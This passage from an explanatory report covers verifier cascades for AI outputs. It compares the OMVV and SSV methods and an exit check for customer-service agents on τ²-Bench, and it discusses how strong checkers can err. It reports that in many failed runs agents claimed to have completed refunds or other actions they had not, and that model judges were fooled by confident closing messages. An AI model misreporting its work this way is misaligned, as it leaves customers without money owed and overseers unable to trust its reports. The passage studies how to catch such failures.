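The second bound limits regret, the extra loss compared with using the best single verifier throughout. Expected regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of candidates, so the average regret per candidate shrinks towards zero. With two verifiers, λ = 0.5 and a 10% chance of random checks, this average is at most 0.028 after 10,000 candidates. The loss doesn't include the resources used by strong checks, so this bound doesn't show that OMVV keeps total resource use low.

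Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV with two small Qwen models as verifiers, whose checks counted as 0.1 and 0.2 of a strong check. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidates per problem, and blocks of easy problems alternated with blocks of hard ones. The table shows false acceptance rates when the target was 20%.

| Dataset | SSV, 1.5B verifier | SSV, 3B verifier | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77% | 58% | 16% |
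| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56% | 84% | 18% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 40% | 33% | 20% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (algebra) | 48% | 26% | 14% |

SSV missed its target in all eight cases. This doesn't contradict its theorem, because the streams had at most 3,000 candidates and the allowance can be very large at that length. But a developer can't rely on the target in a short deployment with a poor verifier. On MATH, the two verifiers gave even wrong answers an average raw score of about 0.83.

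OMVV was 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the better SSV run on each dataset, and its total cost was 2% to 10% lower. On MATH, it chose the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of switching verifiers from that of the agreement signal, which would help less if the generator kept repeating the same mistake. Unlike SSV, if a random check shows that a candidate it was about to accept is wrong, OMVV adjusts its thresholds but still accepts the candidate.

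### An exit check for customer-service agents

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a cheap check without an expensive one behind it. They used *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers and can change orders, refunds and bookings in a database. After each conversation, the model that had acted as the agent read up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and judged whether the task was complete. It couldn't see the database. The benchmark's own check, which was hidden from the agent and verifier, determined which outcomes were correct.

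In the retail trials, six models produced 229 episodes with this exit check, 92 correct and 137 invalid. The verifier rejected 83 of the invalid outcomes (61%) and 16 of the correct ones (17%). Another six invalid episodes didn't count as passes because the conversation hadn't ended normally, which left 48 false passes. The check reduced false passes from 57% of all episodes to 21% and cost less than one cent per episode.

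At least 39% of the accepted outcomes were wrong, much higher than 21%, because the check passed 48 invalid episodes and at most 76 correct ones. Without the check, at least 59% were wrong.

The benefit also varied greatly between models. Compared with matched episodes without the check, false passes fell by 56 to 100 percentage points for Claude Haiku, GLM-4-Flash and Qwen-Turbo, which rarely completed a task correctly without help. For two DeepSeek V4 models, which succeeded about two thirds of the time, they fell by only 6 and 10 points, both compatible with no effect. A developer with a capable agent therefore shouldn't expect the average improvement. In a small airline trial, the verifier again rejected 61% of invalid outcomes, but also 7 of the 17 correct ones.

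### What a strong check behind it would have to catch

The exit check gives only a yes or a no, with no middle range to send to a stronger check, so the developer has to decide which verdicts to check again. Assuming all 92 correct episodes ended normally, a perfect check on the 124 passes would remove all 48 false passes but leave the 16 false rejections. A perfect check on the 99 rejections would recover those 16 instead. For refunds and cancellations, the passes are probably the better place to start, because a false pass can leave a customer without money they are owed.

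The strong check would need information that the exit check lacks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 τ²-bench runs by agents from eight model families. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't, such as a refund with no record in the database. Model judges were poor at spotting these claims because confident closing messages misled them. Across five judges and several prompts, the chance that a judge found a false claim more suspicious than a genuine success never exceeded 65%, even when the judge had the full task specification.

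A larger model reading the same messages could therefore miss many of the same failures. A useful strong check would look up whether the refund exists, is for the right amount, and follows company policy. It would also have to confirm that the agent changed nothing else and gave the customer the right information. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can check the results. Only 3% of failures in those tasks were false claims, though other differences between the tasks may have contributed to the low rate.

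The exit check runs after the conversation, so rejecting an episode doesn't reverse a refund or restore a cancelled order. To prevent this damage, the system would have to run the strong check before any action that can't be undone. SSV can work this way because it can treat each step as a separate candidate, as it did in Sudoku.

### When the strong check is wrong

SSV's guarantee treats the strong check's verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct that check's errors. Suppose 1,000 candidates are wrong, but the strong check would pass 100 of them. With a 5% target, the guarantee limits false acceptances only among the other 900, to about 45. The system could also accept all 100 that the strong check would wrongly pass, for a total of 145, almost three times the 50 that the target appears to allow. When the strong check instead fails a right answer with a high score, SSV raises its acceptance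 threshold and sends more candidates to the strong check.

Checking the database doesn't prevent such errors. *τ²-Bench*'s predecessor sometimes counted an unchanged database as success, for instance when the agent was supposed to refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of that benchmark's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. Strong checks also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts it audited on five benchmarks were wrong, because the checker didn't recognize a valid solution or the task itself was broken.

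In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks of tool use, including τ²-bench's retail tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). Some were correct runs marked as failures, and others were incomplete runs marked as successes. The review took 89 hours of expert time, about 11 minutes per run, which is too slow for every customer request but could be practical for a small random sample.
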